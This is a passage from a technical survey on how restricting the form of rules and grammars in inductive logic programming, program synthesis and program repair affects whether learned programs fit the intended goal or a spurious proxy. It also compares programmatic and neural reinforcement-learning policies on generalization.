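Language bias is the field's term for restrictions on the form of rules. The most popular kind is the mode declaration, which states where a relation may appear in a rule and what kinds of argument it takes. Here are four of them, for learning a relation `target` between a list and a character:

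```
modeh(1, target(+list, -char))
modeb(*, head(+list, -char))
modeb(*, tail(+list, -list))
modeb(*, empty(+list))
```

The word `modeh` applies to the conclusion of a rule, and `modeb` applies to its conditions. A plus sign marks an input, which must already have a value when the program reaches that condition. A minus sign marks an output, which gets its value from the condition. The relation `tail(A,B)` holds when B is everything in A after the first element, and `empty(A)` holds when A has no elements.

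| Rule | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `target(A,B) if tail(A,C), head(C,B)` | allowed | C is a list and B is a character; the rule returns the second element |
| `target(A,B) if head(A,C), tail(C,B)` | excluded | C is a character, but `tail` needs a list |
| `target(A,B) if empty(A), head(C,B)` | excluded | nothing gives C a value before `head` uses it |

The number at the start of a declaration, called the recall, limits how often a rule may use the relation, and a star means no limit. People set it from what they know about the subject. A person has at most two parents, so a recall of two is enough for `parent`. A recall of one for `tail` would be too low in many list problems, because it excludes every rule that has to move two places along a list.

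Declaring types, inputs and outputs mostly removes rules that make no sense, but a proxy goal usually does make sense. "Go to the right wall" and "go to the coin" have the same form and both take a place as their argument, so a mode declaration that allows one will allow the other unless the designer leaves out the word for the wall.

Metarules restrict rules with templates. The best-known one, called chain, is

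```
P(A,B) if Q(A,C), R(C,B)
```

where the learner may replace P, Q and R by any relations with two arguments. Replacing both Q and R by `parent` gives the definition of a grandparent. Replacing them by `tail` and `head` gives the second element of a list, as before. The template cannot produce `father(A,B) if parent(A,B), male(A)`, because `male` takes one argument. For that rule, the designer has to supply another template, `P(A,B) if Q(A,B), R(A)`.

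Cropper and Tourret (2019), in *Logical reduction of metarules*, use the father example to show how an apparently harmless simplification can remove the intended rule. Suppose a designer supplies two templates, `P(A,B) if Q(A,B) and R(A)` and the shorter `P(A,B) if Q(A,B)`. The longer template follows logically from the shorter one, so a procedure that deletes logically redundant templates keeps only the shorter. The learner can then write `father(A,B) if parent(A,B)` but cannot add the condition `male(A)`.

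The result depends on the examples. If the negative examples include a mother, the short rule fails and the system returns nothing, so the designer can see that something is missing. If every parent in the data is a man, the short rule fits all the examples, and the system will later classify mothers as fathers. The corridor grammar that contained only `to_right_wall` had the same fault.

The number of templates and relations determines how many programs the learner has to consider. Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, gives an upper limit of

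(m p^(j+1))^n

programs, where m is the number of metarules, p the number of relations, j the largest number of conditions in a metarule and n the number of rules in the program. With four metarules of up to two conditions, ten relations and a program of two rules, the limit is (4 × 10³)², or 16 million. Doubling the number of relations multiplies it by 64, to about a billion. The finite-hypothesis bound rises much more slowly, from 392 examples to 475 when ε and δ are both 0.05, so a large vocabulary costs far more in search time than in data.

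### The last element of a list

Suppose the task is to learn a program that returns the last letter of a word, from three examples: "machine" gives e, "learning" gives g and "algorithm" gives m. The background knowledge contains `head`, `tail` and `empty`. According to Cropper and Dumančić, a system can learn this program:

```
last(A,B) if tail(A,C), empty(C), head(A,B)
last(A,B) if tail(A,C), last(C,B)
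```

The first rule covers lists with one element. The second rule, that the last element of a list is the last element of its tail, is recursive because it uses the relation it defines. Given "cat", the program moves to "at" and then "t", whose tail is empty, and returns t. It works for words of any length, although the training words had only seven to nine letters. Cropper and Dumančić contrast this with neural networks trained to add ten-digit numbers, which can add 20-digit numbers but are much less accurate with 100 digits.

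If the language bias does not allow recursion, the learner needs a separate rule for each length:

```
last(A,B) if tail(A,C), empty(C), head(A,B)
last(A,B) if tail(A,C), tail(C,D), empty(D), head(C,B)
last(A,B) if tail(A,C), tail(C,D), tail(D,E), empty(E), head(D,B)
```

These rules cover words of one, two and three letters. A word of n letters requires n + 2 conditions, so fitting the three training words takes rules with nine, ten and eleven conditions. The resulting program would be perfect in training but return nothing for "cat", which is a capability failure.

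A different set of training words can produce a confident wrong answer. If every training word has three letters, this rule fits them all:

```
last(A,B) if tail(A,C), tail(C,D), head(D,B)
```

The program returns the third letter, so for "list" it returns s. Allowing recursion makes the intended program available, but the learner may still not choose it. The third-letter program has one rule and three conditions, while the recursive program has two rules and five conditions, so a preference for short programs favours the wrong one. Cropper and Dumančić note that the usual justification for such a preference, that the simpler of two programs with the same training error is likely to do better on new data, is false if taken literally. One four-letter word in the training data would rule out the third-letter program.

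Removing `tail` has a more drastic effect, because the system then finds no program at all. Under the mode declarations above, a rule built from `head` and `empty` can return only the first letter of a word, which is wrong for all three training words. Neither recursion nor longer rules would help. The words "cat" and "car" have the same first letter and neither is empty, so no program built from those two relations can return t for one and r for the other.

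When `tail` is missing, no program fits the examples, so the designer can see that something is wrong. Without recursion, a program does fit, and the fault appears only when someone tries a word of a new length.

### Too much background knowledge

A single extra relation can make a task much easier. Hunter (2021), in *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming*, gives the example of learning to recognise palindromes. Given relations for the first, last and middle parts of a list, a modern system finds a recursive program of three rules in less than a minute. If a person also supplies `reverse`, which is most of the solution, the system finds `palindrome(A) if reverse(A,A)` almost immediately.

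Irrelevant relations harm learning, according to Cropper and Dumančić, who cite a 1995 comparison by Srinivasan, Muggleton and King, among other studies. Srinivasan, King and Bain (2003), in *An Empirical Study of the Use of Relevance Information*, tested a remedy on biochemical data. They relied on experts to judge which relations were relevant, and added groups of relations in that order instead of supplying them all at once. Leaving out less relevant knowledge in this way took substantially less time than using all the background knowledge, but accuracy was about the same. The system also did better than when the groups were added in random order.

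Cropper tested what happens when a system creates too much background knowledge for itself. The system learned programs for up to 20,000 tasks and could reuse each one as a relation in later programs. One version kept every program it learned. Another, which Cropper calls syntactical forgetting, expanded the definitions of invented relations and then stopped using any program whose definition duplicated an earlier one.

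In the first experiment, a robot in a six-by-six grid had to get itself and a ball from one arrangement to another by moving, grabbing and dropping. Each task had a single example, made up of a start and an end arrangement. The version that kept everything lost less than 1 percent of its success rate after 8,000 tasks. Cropper had expected it to become overwhelmed, but it could almost always reuse an earlier program, so it rarely needed more than two new rules. The version that forgot duplicates solved every task, and by 20,000 tasks it was twice as fast.

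The effect was larger in the second experiment, in which the system had to build Lego structures on a board with six positions. The version that kept everything became much worse after 12,000 tasks and solved only about 80 percent of the 20,000 tasks. Again, the version that forgot duplicates solved all of them, and it was three times as fast.

These percentages are shares of tasks for which the system found a program within the time limit. Cropper did not measure whether the programs gave the right answers on new examples. Deleting duplicates is also a special case, because removing one of two identical definitions changes how long the search takes but not which behaviours the language can express. If one definition sends the robot to a wrong goal, deleting its copy leaves that goal available.

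### Irrelevant templates

Cropper and Tourret did measure accuracy on new examples, comparing how the same learning system, Metagol, performed with four different sets of metarules. They made three of the sets by deleting redundant templates from a large collection, using a different definition of redundancy each time.

The subsumption set leaves out any template that is a more specific version of another. The entailment set leaves out any template that follows logically from the others, as in the father example. The derivation set leaves out a template only if the system could build it by combining the others, so it keeps the template required for `father`. The fourth set is the derivation set without templates that have more than two conditions.

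The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the first, the system had to learn which trains belong to a category from features of their carriages. Each of the eight target rules had ten training trains and 200 test trains, half positive and half negative, and the researchers repeated each task ten times. In the second, the system learned to transform strings, for example reducing "Arthur Joe Juan" to "AJJ". The researchers sampled 50 tasks from a collection of 250, with five examples for training and the rest for testing, and did this ten times.

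In the third, the system learned the rules of eight simple games from records of play. In one game, a number falls by one when the player does nothing and returns to five when the player presses a button. Because most examples in the game data were negative, the researchers averaged the accuracy on positive examples with the accuracy on negative ones. The system had ten minutes for each task.

| | Subsumption | Entailment | Derivation | Derivation, short templates only |
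|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, trains | 8 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| Accuracy, trains | 80% | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| Accuracy, strings | 22% | 22% | 32% | 56% |
| Accuracy, games | 66% | 66% | 72% | 73% |
| Seconds to learn, trains | 292 | 342 | 174 | 25 |
| Seconds to learn, strings | 467 | 467 | 407 | 270 |
| Seconds to learn, games | 316 | 316 | 327 | 296 |

In the train tasks, the smallest set had the lowest accuracy and took longest. With only three templates, the system either could not write the intended rule or needed a much longer program. Going from twelve templates to nine improved accuracy because the system did not need the other three. That change reduced the number of candidate three-rule programs from about 10²⁴ to about 10¹⁴. Cropper and Tourret point out that the nine-template set would have done worse if a target rule had required one of the missing templates.

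Some of the differences in accuracy come from searches that ran out of time. On the sixth train task, every search with the entailment set used its full ten minutes, and accuracy was exactly 50 percent, which is what a system would score by rejecting every train. The searches failed to find any rule, rather than choosing a wrong one.

In other cases, the restricted system learned a wrong rule. In one of Cropper and Tourret's tasks, the target rule accepts trains that have a long carriage with two wheels and another long carriage with three. With the entailment set, Metagol learned a program that accepts any train with a three-wheeled carriage. With the subsumption set, the program it learned also required an open-roofed carriage. Metagol returns only programs that fit all of its training examples, so both wrong rules classified all ten training trains correctly. With the short derivation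 templates, it learned a program that agrees with the target rule on every possible train in this world.

This is direct evidence that a restriction can replace the intended rule with a spurious one. The open roof happened to fit the ten trains but had nothing to do with the task. All four versions had the same words for describing carriages and differed only in their sentence forms.

The successful program also differed from the target rule. It requires a long carriage with two wheels and a carriage with three wheels, but it doesn't check that the three-wheeled carriage is long. In this world, short carriages always have two wheels, so the check would be unnecessary. If later trains included short carriages with three wheels, the learned program would accept a train with a long two-wheeled carriage and a short three-wheeled one, which the target rule would reject. The word `long` was available,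 and the system used it for the two-wheeled carriage, but it left out the second check because the shorter program fitted the training data just as well.

### Shrinking the language automatically

Choosing a language bias by hand is difficult, so researchers have tried to automate part of it. The system in *Learning Logic Programs By Discovering Where Not to Search* (Cropper and Hocquette, 2023) examines the background knowledge before it looks at any examples. For instance, if no number in the background knowledge is both odd and even, the system excludes every rule that requires a number to be both. This cut learning times by up to 97 percent.

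In *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (2026), Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna extended the idea to four kinds of pointless rule. The first kind contains conditions that can never hold together, such as a number being both odd and even. The second contains a condition that another one implies, such as requiring an odd number to be an integer. The third retrieves something twice when it can have only one value, such as the first element of a list. The fourth contains a condition that is always true, such as a list having a length.

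Even a small vocabulary can produce many pointless rules. Eight relations allow at least 3,183,545 rules when each rule is limited to four variables and four literals (relations applied to variables). In one case, ten seconds of preprocessing reduced the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds, but accuracy stayed about the same.

That result follows from how the method works. Cropper and colleagues prove that the method never removes an optimal program, meaning one that does best on the training data by a criterion such as having the fewest conditions. If an optimal program pursues a proxy, the method will keep it. The proof therefore assures a designer that the method won't discard the best-fitting program, but not that this program fits the data for the right reason.

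The method can also remove the rule that would have stayed correct after a shift. Cropper and Hocquette acknowledge that the properties their system discovers may hold only in the background knowledge it received. If the later method were applied to the trains, and every three-wheeled carriage in the background knowledge were long, then "long" would be redundant next to "three wheels", and the method would exclude any rule that requires both of the same carriage. The designers' target rule requires both, so the method would remove it from the language before learning began, leaving only versions that accept short three-wheeled carriages.

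Methods that use the training examples to shrink the language carry a further risk of excluding correct programs. Hunter's method derives everything that the background knowledge implies about each example and uses the result to exclude programs. It made learning more than ten times faster on average in a set of train problems, but Hunter proves that it can sometimes exclude correct programs when applied to positive examples. *A study of relevance for learning in deductive databases* (Lavrač, Gamberger and Jovanoski, 1999) defines irrelevant conditions and gives efficient algorithms for eliminating them. If the coin is always next to the right wall in the training levels, a relevance test based on those levels can't determine whether to keep the word for the coin or the word for the wall, so it could discard the word for the coin.

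### Inventing missing words

A learner can sometimes repair a poor vocabulary by defining new relations, a technique called predicate invention. Suppose the background knowledge contains `mother` and `father` but not `parent`, and the system has to learn `grandparent`. Without invention, it needs four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. With invention, it can learn this shorter program:

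```
grandparent(A,B) if inv(A,C), inv(C,B)
inv(A,B) if mother(A,B)
inv(A,B) if father(A,B)
```

The system invented the relation `inv`, which a human reader will recognise as "parent". The two programs give the same answers for `grandparent`, so here invention shortens the program without changing what the language can express.

When the restriction is on the form of rules, inventing new relations can extend what the learner can express. The chain template allows only two conditions, so a single rule can remove the first two elements of a list but not the first three. To remove three, a system can invent a relation that removes two and chain it with `tail`. Invention can also supply relations missing from the background knowledge, if existing relations can define them. For example, to learn the sorting method quicksort, a system needs to split a list around a chosen element and join two lists,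 and it has to invent these operations if the background knowledge lacks them.

Saving invented relations for later tasks helps further. Cropper and Dumančić describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which a system learned 17 string transformations, starting with those it could solve using a single rule. It kept each solution, along with any relations it had invented, as background knowledge for the harder tasks. This way, it solved three tasks that it could not solve when it learned each task separately.

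Predicate invention cannot add distinctions that the existing vocabulary cannot express. Every invented relation is a combination of existing ones, so if `head` and `empty` give the same results for "cat" and "car", anything defined from them will too. Similarly, if nothing in an agent's background knowledge depends on the coin's position, the agent cannot invent a relation that does.

In a policy language, invention can also undo a restriction that the designer made on purpose. Suppose the designer deletes `wall_right` but keeps a relation `right_of(A,B)`, meaning that cell A is immediately to the right of cell B, because the agent needs it for moving around. The learner can then define

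```
inv(A) if right_of(B,A)
```

which is true of every cell that has another cell to its right. If the language also allows "not", then `not inv(A)` is true exactly at the right wall. The deleted word is back under a name that doesn't reveal its meaning. A designer who wants to exclude a proxy must therefore check everything the remaining words can define, and that becomes harder as the language becomes more expressive.

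Most systems in the survey cannot invent new relations. The difficulties include deciding when a new relation is worth having, how many arguments it should take and how to judge its quality. In some systems the user specifies the arguments in advance, which requires knowing roughly what is missing.

### From rules to policies

The results about what a language can express apply directly to policies, because they depend only on the language, not on the data or the learning method. If two situations look the same in terms of every available relation, no policy written with those relations can act differently in them, whether a logic system, a neural network or a person chooses it.

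The accuracy results carry over less well, because in all three of Cropper and Tourret's experiments the test data came from the same source as the training data. The new trains followed the same rule about wheels, the string tests used held-out examples of the same transformation, and the game tests used further records of the same games. A learned rule can score 100 percent on such tests and still fail after a shift, as the missing check for a long carriage shows. The game experiment also concerned the rules of games, such as which moves are legal and when play ends. A system can learn those rules perfectly without acquiring any goal of its own in the game.

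Another difference is that rule learners usually receive negative examples, such as Bob. A CoinRun agent gets the equivalent information only by playing a level where the coin is away from the wall.

Written examples could be an advantage here because a designer who describes situations in logic can write "the coin is on the left and the wall is on the right, so going right is wrong" without building or running a level. Metagol accepts only programs that fit every example, so one such line would exclude the policy of always going right, though the designer still has to think of the case.

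Exact fitting also makes a system reject the intended rule if one example has the wrong label. Many rule learners therefore tolerate some errors, which creates the same risk of keeping a proxy as noisy rewards do. Most systems also assume that every background fact is correct, whereas an agent that sees only pixels would first have to learn from images what counts as a coin.

A policy's actions also affect which situations it faces next. In a train problem, misclassifying one train has no effect on the others. An agent that turns the wrong way reaches cells that a correct policy would have avoided, and its rules may never have been tested there. Cropper's robot tasks are closer to this setting because they involve sequences of actions, but each had one start and one end, and Cropper did not try the learned programs from other starting positions.

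The train problem would be an easy way to test the hypothesis about restricted languages. Researchers could keep Cropper and Tourret's four sets of templates and their training data, and add short three-wheeled carriages to the test trains only. They could then record how often the programs learned with each set accept a train that the target rule rejects, and count separately the searches that found no program. They could also test a version that requires every rule to specify the length of any carriage it mentions. This would allow the target rule and exclude the shortcut, but a designer would have to think of imposing it.

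## Program synthesis tools given richer grammars

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. A synthesis tool searches for that program within some language. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, says this language is usually kept small to speed up the search and limit the tool to "reasonable" programs. In 2019, researchers tested the effect of this choice by giving the same tools the same problems with six grammars, each contained in the next. Testing the hypothesis about goal misgeneralization would take a similar experiment, but without the automatic checker that rejected every wrong program before a tool could return it.

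### A learner and a checker

In syntax-guided synthesis, the user supplies a specification, which is a logical formula stating what the program must do on every possible input, and a grammar, which determines which programs the tool may return. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied tools that search by looping between a learner and a checker. The learner proposes a program from the grammar that fits all the examples so far (at first there are none). The checker then either proves that the program meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the program gives the wrong output, together with a correct output. The learner adds this input and output to its examples and tries again, and each pass through the loop is called a round.

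One of their test problems, fib_19, concerns this short program:

```
start with 0 ≤ m ≤ n, x = 0 and y = m
while x < n:
    x = x + 1
    if x > m: y = y + 1
at the end, y should equal n
```

To prove that y always ends up equal to n, the tool has to find a loop invariant. This is a condition on the four numbers that holds at the start, survives every pass through the loop and guarantees y = n at the end. Suppose the learner proposes `y = m`. That holds at the start, but if m is 0 and n is 1, the first pass makes x and y both 1. The checker returns this state as one that the invariant must accept. If the learner then proposes `true`, which accepts everything, the checker can return a state with m, n and x at 0 and y at 5, which the invariant must reject. This condition works:

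```
y ≤ n and y ≥ x and (y = m or (x ≥ m and x ≥ y))
```

When the loop ends, x has reached n, so y can be neither smaller nor larger than n.

Checking solutions is still standard practice. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) ran language models and the synthesis tool cvc5 on program synthesis problems, and required each solution to pass separate checks against the grammar and the specification.

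### Counting spurious programs

Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting, Ω, as the number of programs in the grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. For a grammar E and a set of examples Z,

Ω(E, Z) = |{e ∈ E : e fits Z and e violates the specification}|.

This number cannot fall when the grammar grows. If E₂ contains all of E₁, every program that counts towards Ω(E₁, Z) is also in E₂. It still fits Z and still violates the specification, so it counts towards Ω(E₂, Z) too.

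Ω is a count, not a probability, so it can stay the same while the risk of learning the wrong goal rises. This happened in the coin corridor after removing `to_coin` from the grammar.

The paper's no-free-lunch theorem applies to any limit on the number of counterexamples a learner may see. If a grammar can express enough different functions, every learner has some solvable problem that it cannot solve within that limit, even if the checker picks the most helpful counterexamples. Some other learner could solve that problem within the limit, so no learner is best for every problem.

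For example, suppose there are three possible inputs and the answer to each is yes or no, which makes eight possible functions. A learner limited to one counterexample proposes one function and may then propose a second after seeing one of six possible counterexamples (three inputs with two answers each). If it always reacts the same way to the same counterexample, it can propose at most seven different functions. If the grammar expresses all eight, there is at least one that the learner will never propose. A grammar with a single function avoids this difficulty because the learner needs no examples, but that function will solve very few problems.

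### Six nested grammars

Padhi and colleagues ran five synthesis tools on 180 loop-invariant problems, including all 127 from the relevant track of a 2018 competition. Each tool had up to 30 minutes to attempt each problem with each grammar. All the grammars contained variables, constants, "and", "or" and "not", and each added operations to the one before. The last two columns show how one tool, LoopInvGen, performed on fib_19.

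| Grammar | What it adds | Seconds on fib_19 | Rounds on fib_19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | = | failed | – |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 0.32 | 19 |
| Octagons | addition, subtraction | 2.49 | 57 |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 2.48 | 57 |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 55.3 | 76 |
| Peano | other integer arithmetic, such as remainders | 68.0 | 88 |

Failures first fell and then rose for all five tools as the grammar grew. The early additions made more problems solvable, but later ones made tools fail on problems they had solved with smaller grammars. CVC4 failed on 21 such problems when the grammar included multiplication by a constant, and LoopInvGen failed on 10 when it included multiplication of variables.

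The fib_19 results show both effects. LoopInvGen found no invariant with the smallest grammar, which cannot compare sizes. It found exactly the same invariant with the Polyhedra and Peano grammars, but needed 31 more rounds with Peano. One condition it generated along the way contained the term x²y > 1, which is irrelevant to how the loop works.

A larger grammar can slow a tool down because the tool has more programs to search. It can also contain more spurious programs, and the learner needs another round each time it proposes one. To separate these effects, the researchers compared pairs of successful LoopInvGen runs on the same problem with different grammars. The run with the richer grammar was slower in 65 percent of pairs. Among these slower pairs, 67 percent had the same number of rounds in both runs, which suggests that the larger search caused the slowdown. Another 27 percent had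 more rounds with the richer grammar, which suggests that spurious programs did, and 6 percent had fewer.

About 18 percent of all pairs therefore had both extra rounds and a slowdown. These figures leave out failed runs, because nobody knows how many rounds those would have needed, so we can't tell from them how many failures spurious programs caused.

### Trying small grammars first

As a remedy, *Overfitting in Synthesis* proposes searching several grammars instead of only the largest. The simplest version, PLearn, runs copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and uses the first solution found. Any solution is acceptable because every program in a smaller grammar is also in the largest one. At each level of expressiveness, the tools failed less often with PLearn than without it, and with PLearn they tended to fail less as the grammars grew.

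Running six copies takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also built a version that searches all the grammars in a single process. For each grammar and program length, it estimates the number of programs as the number of words in the grammar raised to the power of the length, and it searches the smallest groups first. A grammar with five words has about 5⁴ = 625 programs of length four, and one with ten words has about 10³ = 1,000 programs of length three, so it searches the 625 first. It also avoids building the same program twice. On the competition problems, this version of LoopInvGen solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the version that had won the competition solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

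This remedy depends on the checker. If a small grammar contains only wrong programs, the checker rejects them and the search moves on to a larger grammar. Without a checker, the search stops at the first program that fits the examples. In the coin corridor, a learner that started with the wall-only grammar would return `to_right_wall` without trying the grammar that contains `to_coin`.

For the same reason, Padhi and colleagues' analysis excludes tools that work only from examples. Those tools treat any program that fits the examples as correct, so no program they find counts as spurious. In syntax-guided synthesis, a spurious program slows the tool down, but the tool never returns it. An agent's designers lack this protection, because they would need a formal statement of the intended goal that covers every situation the agent might meet, and a way to prove that a policy satisfies it. The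 adversary in minimax-regret training acts as a partial checker, but only on the levels it can reach.

### Partial checks

*WebRelate* (Inala and Singh, 2017) learns programs that build web addresses from spreadsheet rows. It has only examples and a partial check to guide it, and it tries the smaller of its four nested languages first. Suppose a row contains EUR and USD, and the address in the example ends in "eur-usd-historical-data". One program that fits takes the "d" of "data" from the end of "USD", so for a row ending in GBP it would write "pata". The smallest language excludes this program because it does not allow a word to be assembled from pieces.

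The system solved each of 62 tasks in under a second when it tried the languages in order. When it searched only the largest language, which none of the tasks needed, it finished 28 within two minutes. Padhi and colleagues also cite this work as evidence that searching in order requires fewer examples.

WebRelate's partial check runs each candidate program on the other rows and discards it if the resulting address matches nothing in the search results. With a ranking method that includes this check, 85 percent of tasks needed only one example, compared with 29 percent without it. Both figures come from searches that used all four languages in order, so the improvement is not due to restricting the language. This kind of check catches "pata" because no such page exists, but it would not catch an agent that runs competently to the wall, because running to the wall is possible.

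### Richer grammars without a full checker

Automatic program repair provides a closer comparison. A repair tool changes a faulty program until it passes a set of tests, but a patch can pass them all and still be wrong. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) varied which patches two tools could write for 69 real faults in large programs. They judged correctness separately from the tests, and all the correct patches matched the developers' own.

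In the baseline space, a new condition could only test whether a value equalled a constant or differed from it. A richer space added "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two values. The largest space also allowed more complicated replacement expressions and considered 2,000 program statements instead of 200. These are the combined results for the tool Prophet, counting only faults for which the space contained a correct patch:

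| Space | Faults | Correct patch first | Wrong patch first | No patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The second row is good evidence that a richer language can lead to more wrong programs. A correct patch was available for the same number of faults as before, and Prophet found a passing patch for every one, but the number of wrong results doubled. However, search order also matters. Prophet ordered its search using a statistical model of past human patches. The other tool, SPR, searched the same spaces in an order set by hand-written rules and found a correct patch first for 11 of the 19 faults with either set of conditions.

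Better tests reduced the problem but did not remove it. The programming language PHP had 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the study. It typically had tens of passing patches per fault, while the others had hundreds or more. But the richer conditions still reduced Prophet's correct results on PHP from 10 to 7. Language models can now propose patches without a fixed list of permitted changes, and *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) warns that this flexibility also allows more plausible but wrong repairs.

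*Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results with smaller grammars, in a search for formulas that predict share returns. It compared three nested grammars. The largest allowed any well-formed formula. The second excluded formulas that make no financial sense, such as an average over a number of days that is not a fixed whole number, and the third also capped length. As the grammar shrank, the correlation between predicted and actual returns in test data rose from 0.0487 to 0.0512 to 0.0577 for Chinese shares, and from 0.0272 to 0.0413 to 0.0457 for American ones. But smaller grammars also gave better results on the training data, so the search may have found better formulas simply because it had fewer to consider.

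*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) kept the language fixed and studied the length of the answers. Language models received several small artificial worlds in which a hidden formula had determined which objects were labelled, and had to write one logical formula that picked out those objects in every world. Among answers that fitted all the given worlds, those at most one symbol longer than the hidden formula also fitted 77 to 98 percent of new worlds, depending on the model. For longer answers, the range was 7 to 73 percent.

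This supports trying short programs first, but the benchmark's design contributed to the result. Batzoglou had discarded problems that very simple formulas could solve and picked worlds that ruled out likely shortcuts. Another version of the task deliberately let a few shortcuts fit all the positive worlds, then added contrasting worlds to expose them. In that version, short answers fitted only 7 to 17 percent of new positive worlds, and longer ones 1 to 9 percent. CoinRun's original training levels included no contrasting cases.

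Krogmeier and Madhusudan (2025), in *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning*, propose learning the grammar from small tasks, each with training and test examples. They require that, in every task, the shortest programs that fit the training examples also fit the test examples. A wrong program that fits the training examples must therefore be either impossible to write in the grammar or longer than a correct one. They prove that, for a broad class of languages, an algorithm can find such a grammar or show that none exists, but they did not test this experimentally. If a task has the coin on the right in its training example and on the left in its test example, the wall-only grammar fails the requirement, and the two-program grammar meets it only if `to_coin` is the shorter program.

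None of these comparisons of grammars included a deliberate distribution shift. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (Gaba, 2026) describes a 2022 contest that did, but the contest did not vary the grammar. It trained thirteen formula-fitting systems on inputs from −15 to 15 and tested them on inputs from 15 to 40. Most predicted less accurately than a constant guess equal to the average of the test values. The organisers suggested offering users several formulas with similar training accuracy, so that a person could choose the one most likely to hold outside the training range.

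## Programs against neural networks in reinforcement learning

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups trained programs and neural networks on the same reinforcement-learning tasks and reported that the programs performed much better when conditions changed. In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues repeated three of these comparisons and found that networks could often do as well after modest changes to their training. Both sets of results are better evidence about whether skills generalize than about whether goals do, because the new situations were harder or larger versions of the old ones, not cases where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy would lead to different behavior.

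### A racing program that imitates a neural driver

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) introduced neurally directed program search (NDPS) and tested it in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Each policy sets the car's acceleration and steering based on recent readings from 29 sensors.

Their grammar builds on the PID controller, a standard engineering device that keeps a measured quantity near a target. It adds three terms: P is proportional to the current error, I to the sum of recent errors, and D to how fast the quantity is changing. In simplified notation, the grammar is

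```
E → C  |  if B then E else E
C → c1·P + c2·I + c3·D
B → c0 + c1·sensor1 + ... + ck·sensork > 0  |  B and B  |  B or B
```

where each c is a number to be learned. One program that NDPS found for acceleration works like this:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line
then 3.97(0.44 − r) + 0.01·S + 48.79(q − r)
else the same formula with 0.40 in place of 0.44
```

Here r is the current reading of engine speed, q is the previous reading, and S is the sum of the last five errors. If the reading has held steady at 0.40, the program sets acceleration to about 0.16 on the centre line and to zero elsewhere.

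This program uses only two of the 29 sensors, engine speed and position on the track, although the grammar allows a condition to include all of them. The search prioritized shorter program templates, and when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, it kept the one with fewer `if`s.

Searching directly for a program with a high reward is difficult because a small edit can change the reward erratically. NDPS therefore trains a neural driver first and looks for a program that takes similar actions in the same situations. A program that steers slightly differently soon reaches places the neural driver never visited, so NDPS also runs the program, computes what the neural driver would have done at each point, and adds those cases to the comparison data. Without this step, a twelve-hour search found no program that could finish the race. The search also found none when Verma and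 colleagues replaced the grammar with their full policy language, which allows many more programs.

The neural network drove faster than the program on the two training tracks, taking 54 seconds a lap to the program's 62 on the easier track and 110 seconds to its 159 on the harder one. Verma and colleagues then tested both drivers on four unfamiliar tracks, two of comparable difficulty to each training track. The program finished on all four, while the network crashed on every one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

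The program also steered more smoothly, with about a quarter of the network's variation in steering, and tolerated faulty sensors better. On the easier track, the researchers blocked, with 50 percent probability, the two sensors that the program depends on. The program covered 1,976 metres before crashing, compared with 21 for the network.

PROPEL, a later method from *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), trains the neural teacher to stay close to what a program can express. It uses imitation as a projection, mapping an improved policy back to a nearby program in the language. The paper also reports policies that generalize.

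### Searching a learned space of Karel programs

Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a grid with walls and can pick up or put down markers. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, built a system called LEAPS to write programs for it. The grammar has five actions (move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker, put one down) and five perceptions: whether the cell in front, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether a marker is or is not present in the robot's own cell. It also has conditionals and loops, so a program can climb a staircase of any length until it finds a marker:

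```
while noMarkersPresent:
    turnLeft; move; turnRight; move
```

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, does not work well on expressive policy languages. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) explains that these languages are full of discontinuities, so researchers have to use combinatorial search. LEAPS tries to make that search easier by first learning a smoother space to search.

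LEAPS starts from 50,000 random programs, generated without reference to any task. One network learns to turn each program into a list of numbers, and another learns to turn the list back into a program. Two further training objectives favor similar lists for programs that behave alike. For a new task, LEAPS samples lists, runs the programs they decode to, and samples again near the lists whose programs earned the most reward.

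The search method made a large difference even with the same grammar. On a stair-climbing task, LEAPS achieved the maximum score of 1.00. A network that learned to write programs one word at a time scored 0.40, and picking the best of 64 random points in the learned space gave 0.18.

Trivedi and colleagues then tested programs learned on small grids (12 by 12 for the stairs, 8 by 8 for a maze) on grids of 100 by 100. The programs still scored 1.00 on both tasks, while the neural networks scored between 0.00 and 0.04.

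Those low scores have different causes. One network took the whole grid as input and could not accept a larger one, so the researchers retrained it from scratch at the new size. Its scores of 0.00 therefore reflect a failure to learn on large grids rather than to generalize to them. Another network had memory and received the same perceptions as the program. It had scored only 0.13 on the stairs even before the grid grew, but its score in the maze fell from 1.00 to 0.04, which is a failure to generalize.

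A decision tree, which is a program without loops, did little better than the networks on the large grids, scoring 0.00 on the stairs and 0.10 in the maze. The tree had learned by imitating a neural teacher and was already weak on the small stairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of loops. But the result still shows that writing a policy as a program isn't enough to make it generalize.

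### State machines for parking

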